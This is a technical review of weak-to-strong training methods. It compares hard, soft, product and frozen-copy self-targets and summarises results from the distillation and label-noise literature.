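For the same prediction, the entropy penalty's push on class k is pₖ(log pₖ + H), where H is the prediction's entropy. The pushes are 0.13 for A, 0.01 for B and −0.14 for C, so the penalty pushes C down and leaves the choice between A and B almost open. A sharpened target at T = 0.5 with stop-gradient is similar, with pushes of 0.10, −0.02 and −0.08. If the right answer is B and the weak label favors it, the label has much less opposing push to overcome under either soft target than under the hard one. A soft target at T = 1 with stop-gradient contains the same information but still contributes no gradient.

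In *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation*, Luong, Vo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the information in soft labels more even across examples when large models teach smaller ones. They found that a single temperature leaves some soft labels nearly hard and others nearly uniform. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the entropy of the labels ranged from below 2.0 to 4.5, close to the maximum of 4.6. Raising the temperature from 4 to 5 for only the sharpest 5% of labels improved the students' accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points across four pairs of models. Their full method sets each example's temperature in proportion to the teacher's largest logit.

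These gains come from a better model's predictions. Flattening a self-target only weakens the student's prediction. With two classes, the per-example rule also discards the student's confidence. If the two logits are centered on zero, dividing them by a multiple of the larger one always gives the same two numbers, so every self-target becomes, say, 0.9 or 0.1, which is a smoothed hard target. At α = 0.5, a target of 0.9 preserves the student's disagreement with the weak label when w is above 0.1. The method also sets the student's temperature from the student's own logits. For a self-target with stop-gradient, this would make the two temperatures equal and the gradient zero.

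*What Do Students Learn?* (2026) gives every example of a class the same soft label, built from how often the model confuses that class with each of the others, averaged over training. It starts with ordinary training because early predictions are too unstable to be useful. The label keeps the information about similar classes and is less sensitive to one overconfident prediction. In weak-to-strong training, however, the true classes are unknown, so one would have to count the confusions against the weak labels, and the rates would mix the student's mistakes with the supervisor's.

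## Do product targets and frozen copies make soft targets useful?

A soft self-target with stop-gradient adds no gradient because it equals the student's current prediction. One alternative is to multiply the student's probability by the weak label instead of averaging the two, but with its default settings this only makes the student more certain of the supervisor's answer. Another is to take the soft prediction from a frozen copy of the model, which can preserve the student's disagreement with the supervisor. Whether rounding the copy's predictions to hard targets helps depends on how many wrong labels its top answers already correct.

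### The product target

The code that Burns and colleagues released includes a loss of this kind. It raises the student's probability for each class to the power β and the weak label to the power a, multiplies them, rescales the results to sum to 1 and applies a stop-gradient. (The code calls the second exponent alpha, but it has nothing to do with the blend weight α.) With two classes, the target is a sum of logits:

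logit(q) = β · logit(p) + a · logit(w)

The student's probability of "yes" rises whenever q is above p, which happens when

(β − 1) · logit(p) + a · logit(w) > 0

Both exponents are 1 by default. This makes the first term zero, so the direction of the update depends only on whether w is above or below 0.5. With w = 0.3 and p = 0.8, the target is 0.63, so p falls. Under plain training, p would stop at 0.3. With the product target, the target is already 0.16 when p reaches 0.3, so p keeps falling towards 0. A weak label of 0.49 also pushes p towards 0, though far more slowly than a label of 0.01. The product therefore hardens the weak label and does not preserve the student's disagreement with it.

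Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities in this way when it combines two independent pieces of evidence and neither answer is more likely beforehand. The problem is that after the first few steps, the student's prediction already reflects the weak label, so each further step counts that label again.

If β is below 1, the student settles where

logit(p) = a / (1 − β) · logit(w)

With both exponents at one half, the target is the rescaled geometric mean of the two predictions, and the student settles at p = w, as in plain training. For other values of β below 1, the student settles at the same point as in plain training on a weak label with temperature (1 − β)/a, so including its own prediction in the target changes only the speed of training.

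If β is above 1, the student can keep its answer only if its initial logit is more than a/(β − 1) times the supervisor's logit for the opposite answer. With a = 1 and β = 2, the student must start out more confident in its answer than the supervisor is in the opposite one. With a = 1 and β = 1.5, it must start with a probability above 0.84 if w = 0.3. The table compares several exponents for w = 0.3 and p starting at 0.8.

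| β | a | First target q | First gradient p − q | Student ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain training) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.87 | −0.07 | 1 |

When β is 1 or more, every prediction moves toward 0 or 1, so the student becomes overconfident whichever answer it favors. The hard self-target in the confidence loss doesn't cause this, because the weak label's weight in the blended target limits the student's confidence.

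The product target has a built-in warm-up. If the student starts at 0.5 on every example, as it does in the released code, its logit is zero and the first target is w. The code accepts a warm-up length for this loss but never uses it.

The product also needs soft weak labels. If the supervisor gives a class a probability of exactly 0, the target for that class is 0 whatever the student predicts. On generated text, the method therefore needs the supervisor's probabilities for every possible token, because with only a sampled token, the student's predictions would not affect the target.

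### Targets from a frozen copy

A soft prediction from a frozen copy does carry a gradient. The usual form is the distillation loss:

L = (1 − α) · CE(p, w) + α · T² · CE(p_T, s_T)

Here p_T and s_T are the probabilities that the student and the frozen copy give after dividing their logits by T. The gradient is

(1 − α)(p − w) + αT(p_T − s_T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary p − q with a fixed s. In the running example, with w = 0.3, α = 0.5 and a frozen prediction of 0.8, the blended target is 0.55. The student settles there and keeps its answer, whereas a soft target that followed its current prediction would have let it slide to 0.3. At α = 0.5, the student keeps its answer whenever the frozen copy is more confident in that answer than the supervisor is in the other one. If the frozen prediction were rounded, the student would keep its answer against any soft weak label at this α, even if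 the frozen copy had assigned that answer only 0.51. So keeping the target soft lets the student's confidence affect the outcome when the target comes from a frozen copy, but not when it comes from the current prediction.

The effect of temperature depends on where it applies. If T divides both sets of logits, the self-term on its own still pulls the student back to the frozen copy's original prediction, and raising T changes only how the pull varies with distance from it. At high temperatures the pull approaches a quarter of the difference between the two logits, so it stays strong even when both probabilities are close to 1. In the example, T = 2 moves the resting point slightly, from 0.55 to 0.57. If the loss leaves out the factor T², the self-term weakens and the student settles at 0.41, switching to the supervisor's answer. If T = 2 flattens only the target, the frozen prediction becomes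 0.67 and the student settles at 0.48, which is also a switch to the supervisor's answer. Sharpening only the target strengthens the frozen copy's answer.

A frozen copy also makes the product target useful. Training on the weak label doesn't change the frozen logit, so multiplication counts the label only once. With both exponents at 1, a frozen 0.8 and a weak 0.3 give a constant target of 0.63. The condition for keeping the answer is the same as for averaging at α = 0.5, but the product is more confident when the models agree. Two predictions of 0.8 average to 0.8 and multiply to 0.94. The higher figure is justified if the two models make independent errors. Wen and colleagues use the same kind of calculation when they apply Bayes' rule to a frozen copy's predictions.

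How useful a frozen copy is depends largely on when it was frozen. A copy from before fine-tuning has not learned any of the supervisor's errors, but it may not be able to do the task yet. An early checkpoint is a compromise between avoiding those errors and learning the task. However, its own mistakes stay in the target for the rest of training and can outweigh a correct weak label. An averaged copy avoids this because its weights keep following the student's, with a delay. But once the student's weights stop changing, the average catches up and the soft target equals the current prediction again, so at T = 1 averaging has only slowed the student's training.

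The last option is to train a first student to convergence on the weak labels and use its predictions to train a second one. This can help only because a real model shares its parameters across examples and so cannot fit every label separately. If training could set every logit freely, the first student's soft predictions would converge to w, and the second student would train on the same weak labels again. The theory of retraining describes how much this procedure can correct.

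### Retraining on hard predictions

Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) studied the simplest version in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*. They trained a classifier on noisy labels, replaced all the labels with its rounded predictions and trained again. In the notation used here, that is a hard frozen target with α = 1, since the second round doesn't use the original labels.

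Their theorem concerns two classes that a straight boundary separates perfectly, with a gap between them. Each label is flipped with probability f, independently of the example. The classifier adds up the training examples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, and uses the sum as the direction that separates the classes. Mislabeled examples partly cancel correctly labeled ones, but if most labels are correct, the sum still points roughly the right way. The classifier then classifies many mislabeled examples correctly, especially those far from the boundary.

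Das and colleagues proved that the second round improves accuracy if f is close enough to one half and the number of examples is within a certain range. Ignoring constants and the size of the gap, this range is from slightly more than d/(1 − 2f)² to d²/(1 − 2f)², where d is the number of features. The first round's error shrinks exponentially at a rate that depends on (1 − 2f)², while the bound for the second round depends on 1 − 2f. At f = 0.4 these factors are 0.04 and 0.2, which is why the advantage grows with the noise. The theorem does not specify how close f must be to one half, so it does not establish whether the second round helps when the supervisor is wrong 35% of the time.

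They illustrated the result with a simulation that had 50 features, 300 examples and 40% of the labels flipped. Retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the gap between the classes was wide, but left it at 68% when the gap was narrower. The simulation did not include soft labels, so it shows that hard labels can work, but not that they work better than soft ones.

The theorem's classifier learns the task from the noisy labels alone, whereas a strong student may correct some labels using knowledge from pretraining. The theorem also assumes that label errors can't be predicted from the example. But a weak supervisor often fails on the same kinds of question, and a student that has learned this pattern will repeat the errors in its hard predictions.

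In Das and colleagues' experiments, retraining on hard predictions worked better when they used only the examples where the prediction matched the given label. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after adding random label errors to protect privacy. At the highest noise level, accuracy was 57.8% after the first round, 60.1% after retraining on all the predictions and 63.8% after retraining on only the matching examples. The matching examples made up about 31% of the data, and 76% of their labels were correct, compared with 59% of all the predictions and 33% of the given labels. For a small language model trained on news articles, the corresponding accuracies were 69.2%, 75.6% and 81.0%.

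This filter discards the student's disagreements with the supervisor instead of protecting them. It works well with random errors, because the student's prediction rarely matches a random error. But if the student has learned the supervisor's mistakes, the two agree on those mistakes and the filter keeps them.

### When soft predictions correct more than hard ones

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, analyzed the soft version, in which a second model of the same design learns from the first model's unrounded predictions at T = 1. Their classification theorem covers two balanced classes with random label flips and unlimited data. It assumes that examples from different classes have features at right angles and that any two examples from the same class are equally similar. The second model ignores the original labels.

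For a range of flip rates, they proved that the first model gets every mislabeled example wrong while the second classifies everything correctly. For example, solving their equations with 42% of the labels flipped and one permitted strength of regularization gives the first model's probability for the true class as 0.67 on correctly labeled examples and 0.45 on mislabeled ones. The second model moves these probabilities closer to the overall average of 0.58, to 0.60 and 0.55. The mislabeled examples are then above 0.5, so the model classifies them correctly, and the correctly labeled ones lose some confidence but stay correct.

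Hard targets would not help in this setting. The first model's top answer matches the given label on every example, so rounding its predictions would reproduce the noisy labels, and the second model would be the same as the first. Only the probabilities show any correction, with a mislabeled example getting 0.45 for its true class instead of 0. In the simulation with widely separated classes, however, the first model's top answers had already corrected many of the wrong labels, so the rounded labels were better than the originals.

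*Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) gives a formula for the same averaging over many rounds, in which each prediction is a mixture of the example's given label, the average label of examples with the same true class, and an equal share for every class. The given label's share shrinks with each round, so an error fades if most examples with the same true class are labeled correctly.

The assumption of equal similarity matters most for a pretrained student. It rules out a subgroup of similar questions that the supervisor mostly gets wrong. In such a group, the average label is wrong, and repeated averaging would move the few correct labels towards it.

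Das and Sanghavi also studied how much weight the original labels should keep, using linear regression. More weight on the first model's predictions reduces the error that comes from label noise but increases the bias from regularization. The variance along each direction in the data is proportional to

(1 − α · c / (1 + c))²

where c is the strength of the regularization relative to the variation of the data in that direction. At c = 1, the variance falls to a quarter of its original value at α = 1 and reaches zero at α = 2. With enough noise, the best α is therefore above 1, which gives the original label a negative weight. This works because the first model's prediction still contains some of the label's noise, and subtracting part of the label cancels it.

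They found the same pattern with cross-entropy when they trained a final layer on top of pretrained image networks. On several datasets with 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted, values of α above 1 did better than values of 1 or less. These students had useful pretrained features, but the wrong labels were still random. Giving a supervisor's label negative weight would be risky where the label is usually right. It would help with a systematic error only if the first student had not fully learned that error.

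### A direct comparison

The theory closest to this question is in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, by Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025). They compared hard and soft targets for a linear classifier trained on two overlapping clouds of points with randomly flipped labels. The second round trains only on the first round's predictions, and the temperature sets how hard those predictions are. Takanami and colleagues chose the temperature and the regularization that minimized the true error, so the comparison shows each kind of target at its best.

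In a related model with squared loss, the gain from soft predictions was below 0.4 percentage points when labels were clean and the predictions could help only through the extra information they contain. With noisy labels and plenty of data, a second round helped much more, and hard targets achieved nearly all of the improvement. Soft targets had a clear relative advantage when there was little noise or little data, but the total gain in those cases was small.

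Hard targets could at best tie in this comparison, because a hard target is a soft target at a temperature near zero, and the temperature search included that limit. Nearly matching the best soft target is therefore a strong result for hard targets. This result does not show that a hard target beats a soft one at an arbitrary temperature, or that anyone could find the best temperature without true labels.

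The calculation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but its results agreed with simulations. Takanami and colleagues also tested the prediction on photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels flipped, training only the last layer of a pretrained network. At medium dataset sizes, a second round improved performance by about 5%, and hard targets gave a substantial part of the benefit. The advantage of soft targets grew as data became scarcer. The experiment uses pretrained features, but its label errors are random rather than the systematic mistakes of a weaker model.

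More rounds are not always better. With ample data, three rounds with squared loss brought the error close to that of training on clean labels. But when regularization was very strong and there was too little data for the amount of noise in the features, repeating the process endlessly reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

All of these second rounds use fixed rules, such as rounding every prediction or averaging it with the label. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) derives the best rule for combining the given label with the latest prediction in each round, for Gaussian mixtures and a family of generalized linear models. The best rule changes from round to round because the accuracy of the predictions changes. Using a single α and temperature throughout training is therefore a simplification, even in these models.

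### What weak-to-strong theory says about confidence

Two analyses of weak-to-strong training deal directly with confidence. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, proved a bound on the student's cross-entropy loss against the truth:

student's loss ≤ supervisor's loss − R + H + ε

R is the reverse cross-entropy, −p log w − (1 − p) log(1 − w), and H is the entropy of the student's predictions. Every term is averaged over examples and over random variation in training both models. The remainder ε is zero if the student matches a particular average of the supervisors that could have trained it. Since H appears with a plus sign, Xu and colleagues conclude that a more confident student is more likely to outperform its supervisor, and they cite the confidence loss as an example.

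The bound gives only limited support for making a student confident. R − H is the KL divergence of the student from the supervisor, so it grows when the student becomes more confident in any answer the supervisor rejects. With w = 0.3, it rises from 0.53 to 1.14 as p goes from 0.8 to 0.99, whether or not the student is right. If the student is wrong, ε must grow to compensate. The bound also does not distinguish a hard self-target from an entropy penalty, since both lower the student's entropy.

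Their experiments gave mixed support. Training with the confidence loss led to higher accuracy than plain cross-entropy for all six pairs of models on judgments of which chatbot replies are helpful, but for only one of six on judgments of harmlessness.

Xu and colleagues also recommend training with R itself, which is closely related to the product target. Its push on the logit is p(1 − p) · logit(w), which matches that of a product target with β = 1 and a small a, up to a constant factor. Both drive the student to certainty in the supervisor's answer, which helps when the supervisor is right but underconfident. In their tests, reverse cross-entropy kept its accuracy when they moved the labels very close to 0.5, while ordinary cross-entropy lost accuracy quickly. Reverse cross-entropy offers no protection on a question where the supervisor favors the wrong answer.

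The other analysis concerns the loss that ties the student to the weak labels. In *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, which includes KL divergence. They proved that training with any smooth, strictly convex member of the family plus a hard self-target term is equivalent to training with another member, if a suitable function transforms the self-target term. The function can differ between examples, and the theorem assumes the ideal function is used.

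The equivalence therefore does not justify changing the loss while keeping the same confidence term and α. When Yao and colleagues made that change with a weight of 0.5, training with reverse KL divergence gave slightly higher accuracy than cross-entropy in most of their tests. They also proved that the student's error can differ from the supervisor's, in either direction, by at most on the order of the square root of their disagreement. A student must therefore disagree with its supervisor to do much better, but the same amount of disagreement also allows it to do much worse.

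## Which target did best on language tasks?

Among targets built from the student's own predictions, the hard target has the best record on language tasks, but the evidence is limited. It did better than an entropy penalty and a product target in the experiments that introduced it. In a later comparison, the product target did about as well, and some losses with no self-target have matched or beaten both. Nobody appears to have run the most direct test, which would be to train the same student on the same weak labels with self-targets at a range of temperatures.

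### The first comparison

Burns and colleagues tried two loss terms, −(p − 0.5)² and one based on entropy, that reward the student for moving its prediction p away from 0.5. Both helped in preliminary experiments with linear probes, which train only a final layer on the model's frozen internal features. When they fine-tuned the whole model, both terms generally did worse than the hard target.

The reversed sign in the printed entropy term is probably a mistake in the appendix rather than in the code that produced the results, since the term helped with linear probes.

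The squared term is also much weaker than the entropy penalty at the same weight. Its push on the logit is 2(p − 0.5) · p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.096 when p is about 0.79, while the entropy penalty's push peaks at 0.22. If the squared term replaces the self-target term in the blended loss at α = 0.75, a disagreement on a free logit can last only if w is above 0.44. The limit is 0.13 for the entropy penalty, and the hard target has none. A fair test would therefore need a larger weight on the squared term, but the appendix does not give the weights.

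The product target consistently beat plain training on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the hard target. A geometric-mean variant gave no gain, as expected, since it settles at the same point as plain training.

Burns and colleagues describe these results without giving accuracies, and they say that they did not tune the alternatives optimally. They tuned the hard target on eight datasets before testing it on all 22, so its lead may partly reflect the extra tuning.

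### A test on open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model supervising Llama 3 8B. Every model scored almost perfectly on four of the 25 datasets, which left 21 that could show a difference. The hard target with a running-median threshold beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of those 21.

EleutherAI considers this weak evidence. A one-sided paired t-test gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, gave p = 0.079. Counting wins alone gives a more favorable result, because a fair coin would land heads at least 16 times in 21 only 1.3% of the time. The results differ because the hard target's losses were larger than its typical wins. The Wilcoxon result implies that, with the 21 differences ranked from smallest to largest, the five losses had an average rank of about 15 and the wins about 10. A target that preserves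 the student's answers whether they are right or wrong could produce this pattern, but so could chance variation between training runs, and the post does not report how many random seeds were used.

EleutherAI measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" example higher than a randomly chosen "no" example. AUC depends only on how the model ranks the examples, so adding the same amount to every logit could change a student's accuracy but not its AUC. The results therefore do not show whether the median threshold helps the student answer "yes" at the right rate, which is the main purpose of balancing the classes.

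Two other losses, one of them the entropy penalty, were not convincingly better than cross-entropy. At the default α of 0.5, the entropy penalty cannot preserve any disagreement on a free logit, so a run at that value gives little evidence about what a heavier penalty would do.

The other was a "confidence window", which skips examples where the student is already confident, rather than using a self-target. The cutoff is the median confidence of the weak labels. If half of the weak labels lie within 0.2 of 0.5, for example, the student trains only on examples where its own prediction is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the weak label is 0.3, a student that predicts 0.8 gets no gradient from the example and can keep its answer, while a student that predicts 0.65 still moves towards the label. The window protects confident answers without making them more confident, but it also discards correct weak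 labels on those examples.

EleutherAI also used the trained student to relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and then repeated the process once more. It reasoned that a copy that imitated its labels perfectly would do no worse than the first student, and one that imitated them imperfectly might do better. Performance did not consistently improve. Because the default loss in these experiments already included the hard self-target, the test measures whether relabeling adds anything to that loss and is weaker evidence about relabeling after plain training.

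In a related experiment, simple classifiers learned to predict the weak labels from the pretrained student's internal activations, and the student then trained on the classifiers' predictions. This resembles a frozen-copy target with α = 1, since the features come from the model before fine-tuning and the targets no longer include the original labels. The method did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training on many datasets, though occasionally better. Dropping the 10% of examples on which such a classifier disagreed most with the weak label also performed poorly. A similar filter worked well for Das and colleagues, but it only had to remove random label errors.

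Model size may explain why the hard target did so little. EleutherAI estimated where its models would fall on the OpenAI charts by assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On those assumptions, Llama 3 8B used about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute, and the supervisor used about 1/250 of Llama's. The OpenAI charts show little effect from the hard target in that region, although the target raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% at the largest gap between supervisor and student. EleutherAI also suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, no self-target, even a well-tuned one, would help these models much.

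### Hard and product targets side by side

Lang and colleagues compared the hard and product targets directly, using the released OpenAI code with its default settings. The student was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Besides SciQ, they used BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA, which tests commonsense reading. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent. It includes reverse KL for comparison because that method uses no self-target and changes only how the loss measures distance from the weak label.

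| Supervisor and task | Plain training | Hard target | Product target | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 77.90 | 82.20 | 81.60 | 78.50 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 65.89 | 62.22 | 61.02 | 66.29 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 71.99 | 73.37 | 73.40 | 74.10 |
| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 88.10 | 89.50 | 89.40 | 88.60 |
| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 80.85 | 82.53 | 82.47 | 82.62 |
| Qwen 1.8B, CosmosQA | 81.37 | 81.34 | 82.95 | 82.45 |
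| Average | 77.68 | 78.53 | 78.47 | 78.76 |

The hard target beat the product target in four of the six rows, but the averages differ by only 0.05 points. The largest difference, 1.6 points on CosmosQA, favored the product target. Some of the other differences are tiny. The SciQ accuracies of 89.5 and 89.4 differ by one answer if the test has 1,000 questions, which would explain why all the SciQ accuracies are multiples of 0.1.

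With GPT-2 as supervisor, the student gained about four points on SciQ and lost about four or five on BoolQ, whether it trained on the hard target or the default product target. These results do not support the clear lead that Burns and colleagues found for the hard target. The similarity is also surprising because the two targets act differently on a free logit at α = 0.5, where the hard target lets the student keep its answer and the product target eventually moves the student to the supervisor's answer.

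The length of training is a possible explanation. Each run used at most 10,000 weakly labeled examples for two passes, or about 625 steps, and may have ended long before most predictions reached their resting points. If so, the results would depend on the size of the early steps. In the running example, with w = 0.3 and p = 0.8, the first gradient is 0.15 with the hard target and 0.17 with the product, compared with 0.50 in plain training. The two targets are therefore about equally effective at weakening the pull of a label that the student confidently rejects. But this can't be the full explanation, because the geometric mean also reduces the first gradient, to 0.23, and Burns and colleagues saw no benefit from it.

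Reverse KL had the highest average of the four methods in the table, helped by its results on BoolQ with GPT-2, where both self-targets fell below plain training. But its lead over the hard target is only 0.23 points. Yao and colleagues found in their own tests, which had no added label noise, that reverse KL and related losses generally performed about as well as cross-entropy. Lang and colleagues give one accuracy for each method, without a range across random seeds, so these small differences are not enough to rank the methods.

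An adaptive version of the confidence loss, which adjusts the loss according to the difference between soft and hard labels, did worse than plain training in four of the six cases. With GPT-2 as supervisor, it scored 74.00% on SciQ and 67.77% on CosmosQA, both about four points below plain training. Guo and colleagues developed the adaptive version for image models, and its default settings may not suit language tasks.

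Lang and colleagues' selective method, in which a classifier chooses between the weak label and the model's own label for each question, did best in all six cases. With the Qwen supervisor, it reached 90.60% on SciQ, 83.39% on BoolQ and 83.85% on CosmosQA. However, the classifier learns from true labels on another set of science questions, which the other methods don't have, so the method's lead may not be due to self-targets.

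To test how much the extra labels matter, a control experiment trained the student on the same true labels through a separate output layer, but never used the classifier to choose targets. Accuracy was 89.98% on SciQ, 82.56% on BoolQ and 82.27% on CosmosQA. The control achieved about three quarters of the full method's gain over plain training on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and just over a third on CosmosQA. Adding self-labels for the questions the student probably knew, while leaving the other weak labels unchanged, raised accuracy by a further 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 points. Self-labels seem to help when there is a reliable way to choose where to use them, though by less than the headline comparison suggests.

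### Tuned losses on preference data

Xu and colleagues ran the most careful comparison in terms of seeds and tuning, using at least three random seeds and trying several settings for most losses. Their main tests asked models to judge whether chatbot replies were harmless or helpful. On harmlessness, the hard target scored 92.81% against 93.05% for plain training when GPT-2 supervised GPT2-Medium, 94.51% against 93.88% when GPT-2 supervised GPT2-Large, and 95.40% against 95.47% when GPT2-Medium supervised GPT2-Large. It also scored slightly lower than plain training for all three pairs of Qwen models. On helpfulness, it scored higher for all six pairs, by at most 0.15 points for the GPT-2 pairs and by 0.35 to 1.70 points for the Qwen pairs.

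The next table gives average accuracies over the model pairs. It includes Amazon Polarity, a set of product reviews labeled positive or negative. The losses in the last three columns don't use a self-target. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the roles of the student's prediction and the weak label. The symmetric loss is a weighted sum of ordinary and reverse cross-entropy, and the confidence-adaptive loss uses the reverse form only for the least confident weak labels.

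| Task | Pairs | Plain | Hard target | Reverse cross-entropy | Symmetric | Confidence-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 6 | 95.23 | 95.15 | 94.93 | 95.31 | 95.54 |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 67.36 | 67.96 | 68.03 | 68.65 | 68.38 |
| Amazon Polarity | 3 | 95.93 | 96.40 | 96.33 | 96.63 | 96.77 |

The hard target's accuracies are the best of six settings, which combine two maximum weights with three lengths of warm-up, while plain cross-entropy training had only one setting. Even if all six settings are equally good, picking the best of six independent noisy results raises the expected score by 1.27 standard deviations. The small gains on helpfulness with GPT-2 models could easily come from this selection. Selection cannot explain the losses on harmlessness, where even the best of the six hard-target settings usually failed to match plain training.

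The confidence-adaptive loss beat the hard target for 14 of the 15 pairs. Xu and colleagues reported the best of four settings, which also favors this loss, though less than choosing from six would. The settings varied the share of weak labels treated as low-confidence from 5% to 30%. Because reverse cross-entropy acts much like the product target, this loss hardens the supervisor's answer only where the supervisor is unsure. Its success suggests that some of the gain from confidence losses may come from treating low-confidence weak labels as more certain than they are, without protecting the student's disagreements.

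In Xu and colleagues' formula for the hard target, the weight that rises from zero during warm-up applies to the weak labels instead of the self-target. This reverses the original schedule, and a student trained this way would start by reinforcing the arbitrary answers of a newly initialized output layer. The formula probably contains a notation error, since the accuracies are high, but anyone repeating the comparison would need to check the order in the code.

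### The missing temperature test

Much of the later work on language tasks treats the hard target as a fixed baseline. For example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the original implementation, along with the adaptive loss, for text classifiers, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model supervising an eight-billion-parameter one. These comparisons can show whether a new method beats the hard target, but not whether a softer target would have done better than the hard one.

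Two studies from 2026 varied temperature on language models in other settings. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) uses continued pretraining in which a student learns from a teacher's probabilities for the 256 most likely next words or word fragments. A lower temperature brings the target closer to a hard label on the teacher's first choice, and a higher one gives more weight to the alternatives. Higher temperatures improved results on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and temperature had a stronger effect on mathematical generation than on the standard benchmarks. The best temperature may therefore depend on the task. But the targets come from a separate teacher, so the experiment does not show what happens when a student's own prediction competes with a weak label.

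The other study, *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), is closer in one respect, because a model trains on code it generated itself. Each sampled token is a hard target, but the gradient averaged over many samples is the same as for a soft target from a frozen copy of the model at the sampling temperature. At T = 1, with no restriction on which tokens can appear, that average gradient starts at zero. A different temperature, or a rule that excludes unlikely tokens, gives the student something to learn. The model improved even when a high temperature had made the training data very noisy. One set of tests covered 100 combinations of checkpoint and temperature, each repeated ten times. The study used no weak labels, so it did not test how temperature affects whether a student keeps its own answer when a supervisor disagrees.

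A similar sweep for weak-to-strong training would also need to vary α, because a sharpened target with stop-gradient can preserve a disagreement only if T is below α. It should also include tasks with more than two possible answers, because all the self-target comparisons described here used yes-or-no tasks. On those tasks, a soft target can convey only how confident the student is, not how it divides probability among wrong answers.

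## Which target did best on image tasks?

Image tasks can have hundreds or thousands of classes, so they could be used to test whether a soft self-target gains anything by keeping some probability on the runner-up classes. The main weak-to-strong studies on images compare only a hard self-target with no self-target, which leaves this untested. The hard target usually raises accuracy by well under one percentage point, although in one study it cut accuracy by 17 points on two tasks. The closest comparisons of hard, soft and entropy-based targets come from a different problem, in which a trained classifier adapts to new images without labels.

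### Three losses on photographs

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, compared three ways to train a larger image classifier on a smaller one's labels. Plain distillation (KD) fits only the weak labels. AugConf is their name for the confidence loss with one α for all images and a hard self-target, the student's top class. AdaptConf uses the same self-target but computes a separate weight for each image. They ran the losses on weak labels alone and then with the true labels added. The第二 setup shows whether a poor supervisor harms a student that already has good labels.

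The table gives accuracy in percent for four pairs of models. iNaturalist has photographs of about 8,000 species, far more classes than CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. ViT-B is a transformer pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet images, while the students on CIFAR-100 were trained from scratch.

| Task, supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student on true labels | Training labels | KD | AugConf | AdaptConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
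| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 to ResNet50 | 66.85 | 80.43 | weak | 73.32 | 74.48 | 74.67 |
| | | | weak and true | 78.64 | 80.75 | 80.98 |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV1 to WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 77.20 | weak | 76.45 | 76.37 | 76.66 |
| | | | weak and true | 78.02 | 77.92 | 78.55 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 to ViT-B | 80.36 | 83.53 | weak | 82.32 | 82.38 | 82.51 |
| | | | weak and true | 83.62 | 83.70 | 83.86 |
| iNaturalist, ResNet101 to ViT-B | 67.42 | 75.28 | weak | 71.57 | 71.73 | 71.99 |
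| | | | weak and true | 75.60 | 75.90 | 76.03 |

When the student trains on weak labels alone, self-targets raise PGR most for the MobileNetV2 pair, from 0.48 with KD to 0.56 with AugConf and 0.58 with AdaptConf. On ImageNet, PGR is 0.62 with KD, 0.64 with AugConf and 0.68 with AdaptConf. AugConf correctly classifies about 30 more of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images than KD does.

The differences are small but consistent. Guo and colleagues report 22 comparisons of the three losses on these datasets. AugConf beat KD in 20 of them and AdaptConf beat AugConf in all 22, by a median of about 0.2 points in both cases. Many of the comparisons share a supervisor, a student or a dataset, so they are not independent. Even so, chance variation between training runs is unlikely to produce such a one-sided count.

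DKD, a form of distillation that weights the correct class separately from the others, also produced gains of this size without a self-target. It beat AugConf in 4 of the 15 comparisons that included true labels.

With true labels added, KD lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 80.43% to 78.64%, while AugConf raised it slightly, to 80.75%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the student's own predictions counteract the bias of a poor supervisor. A simpler possible explanation is that AugConf gives the weak labels a weight of only 1 − α, so the true labels count for more. This can't explain the whole pattern, because AugConf also beat KD by 1.16 points when the student had no true labels. A KD run with the same reduced weight on the weak labels would separate the two explanations.

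Few-shot tests, in which a model must tell five new classes apart after seeing a few examples of each, gave a similar result. The student scored 65.08% without a supervisor. With a supervisor that scored 59.20%, it fell to 63.43% using KD but reached 65.15% using AugConf. With a supervisor that scored 66.51%, above the student's 65.08%, it reached 65.93% using KD and 65.78% using AugConf.

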